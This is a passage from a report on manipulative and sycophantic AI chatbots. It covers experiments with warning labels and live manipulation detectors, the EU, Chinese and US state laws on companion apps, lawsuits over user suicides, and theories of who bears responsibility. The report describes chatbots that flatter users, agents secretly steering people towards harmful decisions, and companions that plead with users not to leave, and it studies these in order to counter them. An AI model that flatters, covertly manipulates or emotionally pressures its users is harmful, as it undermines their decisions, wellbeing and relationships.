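Warnings seem to work less well against sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel, and the chatbot always took their side. Some saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A second group's banner added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

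The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but had no clear effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

The paper's title slightly overstates the findings. The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter, but the confidence intervals for the stronger banners extend to reductions of about 0.2 in people's sense of being right. A small but worthwhile benefit therefore remains possible. The experiment also had no group with an impartial chatbot, so it can't establish how much of the flattery's effect remained despite the warning.

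Even so, flattery is plausibly harder to resist than an opponent's argument. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI usually argued against what people already thought, and a warning gave them a reason to keep their own view. A flatterer tells people what they would like to believe, so they have little reason to look for a flaw. They may also accept that chatbots flatter other people but assume that this one has judged their own case fairly. The banners did not change how understood people felt, which could be another reason the flattery continued to influence them.

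The results for ebook sales fit this explanation. Salvi and colleagues paired "Sponsored" labels with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, yet the labels made no clear difference. Someone who wants a good mystery has no earlier opinion to defend when the chatbot recommends a sponsored book.

### Labels during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that labels a chatbot's untrustworthy replies as they appear, which a warning at the start of the conversation can't do. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite that was secretly steering them towards something harmful. For instance, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Each person sent seven to ten messages, and about half of the participants, chosen at random, had the interface.

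After the chatbot's third reply, these people got a notice that it could be manipulative, along with a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative words, explained how the tactic might work and revealed its hidden aim. A summary designed like a nutrition label kept count over the whole conversation.

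People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points. This 78% reduction was larger than those in the experiments with warnings, though the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone what the agent had been trying to do. People who had talked to it without labels still rated its advice more highly than the others did, which suggests that a correction after the conversation does not fully replace a warning during it.

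Few people used the labels to confront the agent. Participants challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages and offered no resistance in 40.5%. People who went along with the agent more often tended to move further towards its aim, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

The main weakness is that the interface took its labels from the agent's own plan, which set out a tactic before each reply. A real manipulator would not supply such a plan, so an interface would have to detect the tactics from the text alone. When the researchers had another model try this, it hardly agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The result therefore estimates what nearly perfect labels could achieve.

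The experiment also tested only a manipulative agent, so it couldn't measure the harm from false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 80% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 90 replies in 1,000 are manipulative, which is close to the rate for Gemini 3 Pro when it had only a covert goal, the detector will flag 72 of them and 91 honest ones. More than half of its warnings would be wrong, and people would soon ignore them or start to distrust good advice.

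Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a more realistic system, in which a separate model reads the conversation and an animated dog warns the user. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of manipulative behaviour. Without help, people accepted 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them towards. Live warnings reduced this to 53.7%, while briefing people beforehand on manipulative tactics had no clear effect.

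The groups had only about 30 people each, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Live warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. When asked to flag manipulative replies, 80% of participants flagged none. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering replies but followed 77% of the recommendations that came with flattery. A company that judged a warning by whether users could identify the tactic afterwards might reject an effective warning.

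### Deciding before seeing the answer

Over-reliance calls for a different remedy, because even an AI designed to help can be wrong. One option, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the most effective designs.

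Later results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs did particularly little for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most inclined to accept an answer without checking it. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment, people who had to write a response to the live warnings followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations. That was not clearly better than having no warning, and no better than having a warning they could simply read.

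A prompt that makes people think harder can leave them less accurate. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90 questions out of 100. If answering before they see the AI's answer raises the share of its errors that people correct from 20% to 50%, they get three more questions right. But if they also become attached to their first answers and reject 5% of the AI's correct answers, they lose 4.5 questions, for a net loss of 1.5.

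The prompts are easier to justify when the person needs to learn. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people retained knowledge only when they actively considered an AI's recommendations. A trainee pharmacist who works out each answer before seeing the software's may make a few more mistakes on practice cases, but she may also be better at catching the software's mistakes once she has real patients.

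## What do laws and courts require of companies?

A company that profits from long conversations has little reason to adopt a safeguard that shortens them unless the law requires it. The European Union bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm. China, California and New York have written rules for companion chatbots that impose specific duties, such as reminders and crisis referrals. In American courts, users and bereaved families rely mostly on much older laws about dangerous products and dishonest business practices.

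### The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act sets four conditions, and the ban applies only if a case meets all of them:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
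4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament then sought to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that change, a guilt trip that the user could see would probably have been lawful.

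In *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission explains how it interprets each condition. Its interpretation is not binding. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission says the ban covers a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if nobody at the company wanted this, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. It cites Carroll and colleagues in support. However, it exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. A guilt trip that a model learned from novels is arguably also incidental, so a company's precautions may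 matter more than where the behaviour came from.

Regulators normally decide whether a technique distorts behaviour by considering its likely effect on an average member of the group the system targets, a standard that comes from consumer law. This standard would miss a chatbot that behaved badly only with a few susceptible users, as one did in simulations by Williams and colleagues. The European Commission therefore allows regulators to consider the effect on specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

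The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Act doesn't define "significant", but the Commission suggests weighing how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Small effects can add up to significant harm. A company isn't responsible for harm that it could neither foresee nor control, such as a user's depression after events elsewhere in their life.

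This threshold excludes much of what philosophers would call manipulation. If Maria's pharmacy frightens her into paying a few euros more for the branded tablet, it has wronged her, but the Act probably doesn't apply because the loss is small. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive might apply, since it bans misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Poverty counts as a vulnerability, but the European Commission says loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. A company that exploits a lonely adult can still break the law, but the regulator would have to meet the stricter conditions of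 Article 5(1)(a).

Both bans apply to general-purpose chatbots. The Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, so a firm that builds a companion app on another company's model is usually a provider too. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation, and businesses that use the systems not to bypass those safeguards.

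National authorities enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would face a fine of at most €350,000.

### Would the ban cover a companion that pleads?

Suppose a companion app answers every goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you." De Freitas and colleagues found similar replies on several popular apps. If the app is available in the EU, it meets the first condition.

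It probably meets the second as well. The plea uses guilt, and it is deceptive if the system has no needs, though it isn't subliminal. The company could not defend itself by saying that users can see what the app is doing, because the Act's introductory text mentions techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. The legal test is therefore broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The company might argue that a user wrote the character that way or that the model was imitating fiction, but either argument would be weak if the company had ignored complaints about these replies.

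The third condition is more doubtful. In the farewell experiment, people stayed less than half a minute longer after a plea like this than after an ordinary goodbye, and a user who stays that long to be polite has hardly lost the ability to make an informed decision. The case would be stronger if the app pleaded every night and the user regularly stayed up until 3 a.m., or turned down invitations because the companion would be "alone".

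Significant harm would be the hardest to prove. The European Commission gives two examples of companion apps that imitate human emotion. The first may cause significant harm because it makes users emotionally dependent, encourages behaviour resembling addiction and could lead to suicide. The second is lawful because, although it makes users more engaged, it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The examples show what a regulator has to find out, but not how to decide which description fits a real app.

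The company could cite the British trial, which detected no harm to emotional health from friendlier chatbots, and the regulator could cite the French one, in which daily personal conversations left people lonelier. But neither trial tested pleading. The company's own records would be stronger evidence for the regulator if they showed that users who often heard the plea slept less or complained that they couldn't stop.

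One plea to an adult is therefore probably lawful under the AI Act, but nightly pleas to a 13-year-old would be much riskier for the company. The Commission considers children especially prone to forming attachments to AI. As an example of harm under Article 5(1)(b), it describes a system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children by simulating emotion. The regulator would still need evidence about this app and its effect on children. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violating them carries the Act's highest fines.

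### China regulates dependence directly

China's rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to companies that offer the public in China a service that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and provides continuing emotional interaction. App stores must check that these services have completed the required safety assessments.

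City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of all 32 articles, shows that some of them closely match problems researchers have studied. Article 8 forbids companies to pander to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their legal rights or interests. Article 10 forbids companies to make it a goal of their service to replace social contact or cause dependence.

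These provisions have no threshold of significant harm, but the ban on pandering still requires damage to someone's relationships, which can be hard to prove. Other duties are easier to check:

- **Leaving:** When a user asks to leave, through a button, a voice command or a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not hold them back by continuing the conversation.
- **Reminders:** The company must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. It must remind them again if they show signs of excessive dependence, and draw attention to the time after every two hours of continuous use.
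- **Crises:** If a user is in extreme distress, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If they clearly indicate that they are about to harm themselves, the company must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact.
- **Minors:** Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services, and companies must provide a mode for minors with time limits and parental controls.

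The companion that pleads with users to stay would face more legal risk in China than in the EU, because a regulator there could apply the rule on leaving without measuring harm. It is not entirely clear what counts as a request to leave. Pressing "exit" clearly does, but saying "I should probably get some sleep" may not.

The duty to contact someone in an emergency requires much more of companies than showing a hotline number, because they must also collect contact details and judge from a conversation whether a life is at risk. It could save a person who would have ignored the hotline number. But the call might endanger someone whose emergency contact is a violent husband, and people who know about the rule may stop confiding in the chatbot.

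China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, provided that these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A general-purpose chatbot is therefore not automatically exempt. One that comforts a user every evening and remembers their troubles seems to fall under the rules, whatever the company calls it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the rules probably don't apply to companies abroad, because the rules don't mention such companies.

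Companies must assess a service's safety before launch and report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how the company handles crises, so regulators receive information that is largely secret elsewhere.

The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement, together with other agencies. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious violations run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. A large company could easily pay this, but the agencies can also order it to stop offering the service. Article 8 protects users, but it also bans content that conflicts with "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", so the same assessments help the state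 control what chatbots can discuss.

### California and New York

California's governor approved the state's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell people that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, they must also have and publish procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users to crisis lines. Operators have further duties towards users they know to be minors, including reminding them that the chatbot is an AI and taking measures against sexual content.

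From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports will include how often the operator referred users to crisis services, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. This number will be difficult to interpret because an operator could report more referrals if more of its users are in danger or if its software detects danger better. It also won't show whether users contacted the services.

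The statute covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Because coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, a general-purpose chatbot may well be covered even if its maker never advertised it as a companion. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* likewise warns that the law could affect chatbots not designed purely for social interaction.

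People who suffer an actual injury because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, an order to stop the violation and their lawyers' fees. Such lawsuits could seriously threaten an operator if many users sue over the same failure. But a user whose AI companion only pleads with them to stay would have difficulty suing, because the law has no rule against making it hard to leave.

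New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it applies to operators of systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversations. A general-purpose chatbot that behaves like a friend might be covered, but one that only answers isolated questions would not.

The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires them to tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. Only the state's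 attorney general can enforce the law. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day, with the money going to a suicide prevention fund.

| | EU AI Act, Article 5 | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Providers and professional users of any AI system | Providers of continuing emotional interaction; app stores | Operators of companion chatbots | Operators of AI companions |
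| **General-purpose chatbots** | Covered | Covered if they provide continuing emotional interaction | Probably covered if they can sustain a relationship | Covered if they simulate a human relationship |
| **Pleading with a user who wants to leave** | Banned if it distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely | Banned if it obstructs leaving | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| **Who enforces it** | National authorities | Internet regulator and other agencies | Injured people, through the courts | Attorney general |
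| **Main sanction** | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Up to 200,000 yuan; order to stop the service | Damages of at least $1,000 | Up to $15,000 a day |

China, California and New York all require companies to tell users, at least in some circumstances, that they are talking to an AI. Disclosure costs companies little and is easy to verify, but the label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested didn't make a chatbot less persuasive. Disclosure may be more helpful to users who have come to believe that an AI companion is a real person.

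### Federal bills and the Federal Trade Commission

Members of Congress have proposed stricter national rules. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The AI LEAD Act, introduced a month earlier, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law. It would also settle whether a chatbot is a product, a question that state courts might otherwise answer differently.

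In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and limit harm to children. The companies include Character Technologies, which is known for companion chatbots, and makers of general-purpose chatbots such as Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI. The FTC used its power to gather information for a study, so the orders don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The answers could still lead to enforcement, because federal law already bans unfair and deceptive practices by almost any business.

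### Suing over a dangerous design

Families who sue chatbot companies usually make several claims at once. One is design defect, the claim that the product was unreasonably dangerous. Depending on the state, the court may ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits when a safer design was feasible. The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues could help families meet the second test, because one of the apps, Flourish, never pleaded with users to stay, which suggests that a safer design is feasible.

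In a failure-to-warn claim, the family argues that the company knew, or should have known, about a danger users would not expect, and didn't tell them. The family normally also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues could make that harder to show, because people warned that a chatbot might flatter them were influenced about as much as people who weren't. But the same result could strengthen a design claim, because the company can't easily argue that a warning would have been enough.

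Both claims require the court to treat a chatbot as a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and lawnmowers, and American courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas in a book or film. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, the company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims.

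Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in central Florida, allowed most of the case to continue in May 2025. She accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech.

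The distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses works for some features. A missing age check is clearly design, while a character's opinion about politics looks like expression. A character's plea for the user to stay could be either. The company can argue that the plea is just words, and that a judge who penalises it is censoring fiction. A family can reply that the app produces these pleas when a user tries to leave, and that the company could have prevented this without banning any idea.

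The ruling shows that such claims can survive an early attempt to dismiss them, but not that they would succeed at trial, because at that stage a judge assumes that the family's factual allegations are true. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026 without admitting liability, so no jury considered the evidence and no higher court reviewed the reasoning. Other courts can find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

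In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman over the addictive design of their platforms. Her lawyers focused on how the companies had built the products, partly because a federal law, Section 230, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The verdict suggests that jurors will accept that a design can harm someone even when no single post did. It doesn't bind other courts, and an endless feed is easier to separate from speech than a chatbot's replies are. But a chatbot company will find it harder to blame its users for content that its own model generated.

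### How companies defend themselves

Causation is likely to decide many cases. Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the death, but they make exceptions, for example where the defendant could foresee the suicide. Chat logs may help families show this, because a company can hardly claim that nothing in the conversation pointed to the danger if the person mentioned suicide many times. The logs can also help the company if they show that the person was suicidal before using the product. OpenAI makes that argument in the lawsuit brought by Adam Raine's parents.

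OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT, citing terms of use that forbid users to seek help with self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent. But under product liability law, a company may have to guard against misuse it could foresee. It is hard to call such conversations unforeseeable now that OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning. However, OpenAI published that estimate six months after Adam died, so it doesn't establish what the company knew at the time.

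Terms of use are also a weak defence against some claimants. A minor can usually cancel a contract, and Stein-Erik Soelberg's contract with OpenAI could not by itself take away the rights of his mother, whom he killed. The terms may be a stronger defence against an adult who clearly agreed to them, although courts often refuse to let a company use fine print to avoid liability for serious injury.

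In the Gavalas family's lawsuit, Google says that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line. That is a defence to the claim that the company gave no warning, but a weaker answer to the claim of defective design, because a product that gives a warning and then resumes the dangerous behaviour may still be defective. A jury would have to decide whether the referrals were a reasonable precaution in that conversation.

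### When a state sues

State governments can often sue without having to prove that an app caused a particular death, which is the most difficult question in these cases. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under its consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. To show deception, a state typically has to prove that a company misled people about something important, for instance by presenting an app as safe for children while knowing that it wasn't.

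Deception is a practical claim against a company whose chatbot says it is a licensed therapist, or one that exaggerates its safeguards. Evidence such as the crisis tests Oregon cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI is much easier to collect than proof of what caused a suicide. But a company could fix a purely deceptive practice by describing its product honestly. If it fully disclosed a design that makes users attached, a state would probably have to show that the design itself was unfair before the state could make the company change it.

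### Europe's new rules on defective software

American courts are still working out whether software counts as a product, but the EU has settled the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers. The directive therefore covers general-purpose chatbots. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

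An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a user who develops clinical depression could have a claim. A user who is more attached to a companion than they would like, or who has forgotten how to write without help, probably could not. Maria couldn't recover the extra price of the branded tablet either, because the directive doesn't compensate purely financial losses.

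A company can remain liable for defects that arise after the sale if they result from updates under its control. This matters for chatbots because an update can suddenly make a model more flattering, as one of OpenAI's did in April 2025. The directive also prevents companies from excluding this liability in their terms of use.

Its rules on evidence may help claimants most. If a person presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. A family might use a disclosure order to obtain a company's internal tests and records of how its model changed.

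## Who should bear responsibility?

A court can make a company pay for harm after it happens. But most people whom a chatbot flatters or steers will never sue, so it also matters who ought to prevent the harm. The duty to prevent harm and the duty to compensate for it can fall on different parties. For example, a large company may be best able to compensate a bereaved family even if a doctor had the last good chance to help.

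Responsibility for a harm commonly depends on five questions: whether someone controlled its cause, knew of the risk, profited from it, could easily have prevented it, and had the consent of the person harmed. In Maria's case, all five are reasons to hold the pharmacy responsible. It wrote the hidden instruction to sell the branded tablet, knows that the generic is just as good, earns more from the brand, and could delete the instruction in a minute. Maria agreed to talk to a chatbot, but she didn't consent to its hidden sales target.

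In other cases, the grounds for responsibility conflict. A start-up that runs a companion app on another company's model may profit most from a user's attachment but have little control over how much the model flatters. Profit is also a poor ground by itself, because a shareholder can profit without knowing or controlling anything. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) offers a better ground, which is that one party exposes another to a risk that the other does not impose in return. Two drivers expose each other to similar dangers, but a chatbot's user poses no comparable risk to the company. On this principle, the company may owe the user compensation even if preventing the harm would have cost more than the harm itself.

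### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should usually fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (a Spanish translation of their article on strict liability), show how other rules can make prevention needlessly expensive. Suppose an accident would cost $100, and a company could prevent it for $5 or the victim for $50. If the law denies compensation to victims who could have protected themselves for less than $100, the company may do nothing and leave the victim to spend the $50, which is $45 more than necessary. Guaranteed compensation can cause the opposite problem, because the victim then has no financial reason to take a precaution that would have been cheaper than the company's.

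Under their test, a court decides only who was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the comparison, not whether the accident was worth preventing. Sometimes one party is better at judging and another at acting, and the court must then weigh the two advantages. This is likely to happen often with chatbots. A developer can learn from millions of conversations how often late-night use goes with distress, but only the user can stop chatting and call a friend.

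*The Economics of Strict Liability* describes the economist Mario Rizzo's objection that when technology keeps changing, courts can't reliably identify which party could have avoided the harm more cheaply. He would rather hold whoever caused the harm liable, even if they behaved reasonably. His objection has some force here, since nobody knows what it would cost to make an AI companion less habit-forming without also making it less comforting. But some comparisons are easy, including the pharmacy's.

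### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands," in which many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering fits this description, because everyone who worked on one of its changes could say their own part had looked fine.

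Thompson does not think this excuses everybody. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it excused one person, it would excuse everyone else too. A companion company therefore can't defend its pleading chatbot by pointing out that a rival would have sold one. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely.

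Even after everyone has taken their share of the blame, the harm may be far larger than any individual's fault. Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must watch for and correct flaws in how an organisation works, so that it is clear whom to blame if they fail. A chatbot company could, for example, name someone with the power to delay an update that tests badly for sycophancy.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias raises a different problem, about machines that learn. He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. But suppose a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. Neither the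 manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and that society must either stop using such machines or face this "responsibility gap".

The argument is weaker for chatbots than it first appears. The model behind a chatbot normally stays the same between updates, and the company decides when to update it and what to test. Because every conversation is different, a chatbot can still surprise its maker, and perhaps no one can fairly be held responsible for a single bizarre reply. But the company can be held responsible for releasing a model without testing it for sycophancy. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly describing their dangers.

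Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Most cases in this field look like fragmented responsibility. If the pharmacy's chatbot falsely tells Maria that generics are weaker, the pharmacy is responsible for the aim, and the developer may be partly responsible for a model that lies so readily.

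### What each party can see and change

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training data, rewards and test results | The model's habits; rules that deployers can't override |
| Deployers | The system prompt, their own chat records and sales | The chatbot's aim, character and memory; how easily users can leave |
| Advertisers | What they paid for and what sold | Whether they reward views, clicks or sales |
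| Adult users | Their own lives outside the chat | How long they talk; whether they get a second opinion |
| Parents and schools | A child's sleep, mood and schoolwork | Access, house rules and lessons |
| Employers and clinicians | How someone works or feels over time | When staff use AI; what patients are asked about it |
| Independent evaluators | Replies to test messages; internal records if they have access | What everyone else knows about a product |
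| Regulators | What companies report or investigators uncover | Duties, penalties and evaluators' access |

Nobody on this list sees everything. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, contrasts chatbots with billboards, which rivals and journalists can also see. A personalised pitch in a private chat leaves no public trace, so outsiders have less chance of exposing a falsehood. Lachman overstates the problem in saying that nobody audits these conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both analysed theirs, although they chose what to measure and publish.

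An advertiser can influence a chatbot's conversations without reading them. If it pays the deployer for each sale, it rewards whatever the chatbot did to get the sale, including lying. It could instead pay a fixed fee for a labelled advertisement, or insist on the right to have someone test the chatbot.

Employers can have a weaker claim to innocence than advertisers. Lachman imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout and her money troubles after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers shifts at reduced pay, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The hospital benefits if she accepts, and what she has told the chatbot reveals which argument would persuade her. She can't switch chatbots as easily as a shopper can, because this one comes with the job. The hospital could solve much of the problem by keeping personal conversations out of any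 system that fills shifts.

Clinicians can ask patients about their chatbot use, which takes a minute and may reveal more than the company's records do. Schools can choose a tutor that gives hints instead of answers. Parents can set rules at home, though only for the chatbots they know about. None of these people created the risk, so it would be harsh to hold them as responsible as the company that did, but they do have chances to notice trouble.

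Evaluators need to be independent, but the most useful knowledge often comes from inside the organisation. Thompson found the same tension in oversight generally. An evaluator who depends on a company for access to its models may hesitate to publish a damaging result. A legal guarantee of access would help, and only regulators and legislators can provide one.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. American state legislatures have nonetheless introduced around 100 chatbot bills this year, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

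### Developers or deployers first?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for placing more liability on developers. It cites economic analyses by Buiten and colleagues and by Price and Cohen, which found that developers tend to be the ones who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The companies that operate AI systems can prevent less harm as models become more autonomous, or as developers come to know much more about the models than operators do. The paper is about catastrophes, but its reasoning also applies to everyday flattery. If a thousand app makers each spent $10,000 testing the same model for sycophancy, they would spend $10 million on work its developer could do once, and none of them could retrain the model afterwards.

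The best objection to holding developers responsible is that they can't tell good uses from bad ones in advance. A model that can comfort an isolated pensioner can also help a company exploit him. If developers were liable for every misuse, they might remove this ability, and the people who benefit from it would lose it. Developers also can't do much about a group that downloads an open model and trains it to be more persuasive.

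*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests a reasonable limit on developers' liability. It would treat developers as knowing about any danger that their own records or risk assessments had revealed, but they may not be liable for what happens when someone deliberately bypasses robust safeguards. A developer could then avoid being treated as knowing about a danger by keeping poor records. The rule should therefore also require developers to look for dangers, which would follow from Thompson's point that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

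The argument for holding deployers responsible first is that they decide what a chatbot is for. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) comes closest to this position. It would place liability first on a deployer who adapts an open model for a specific purpose, but it recommends joint liability for developer and deployer when a system keeps changing in response to users' data. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Ayres and Balkin's related principle that people should not owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. If a pharmacy's chatbot lies to Maria, the pharmacy should not be able to blame the model's personality, just as it could not blame a shop assistant's.

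A company that deploys a model may have no way to detect a problem in it. For example, an app maker can test its companion carefully in March, and the developer's update can make it much more flattering in April. Many app makers are also too small to compensate anyone harmed. Making them solely responsible would protect the developer, which has the most control.

Companies can divide some of this responsibility among themselves. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) notes that a contract can shift liability to the developer by requiring it to cover the other party's losses. A large retailer may be able to negotiate such a clause, while a start-up probably has to accept the developer's standard terms. A contract between two companies should not reduce what they owe to a user who never signed it.

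### Should adults look after themselves?

A third position holds adults responsible for their own choices if they were fairly warned. It has a long history in debates about ordinary products. Hylton (2013) cites the economist James Buchanan, who wrote *In Defense of Caveat Emptor* ("let the buyer beware") in 1970, and the legal scholars Polinsky and Shavell, who consider the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products. An article from the Cato Institute describes the traditional rule that people who knowingly accepted an "open and obvious" risk had to bear the loss. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on the user's responsibility, although Adam Raine was only 16.

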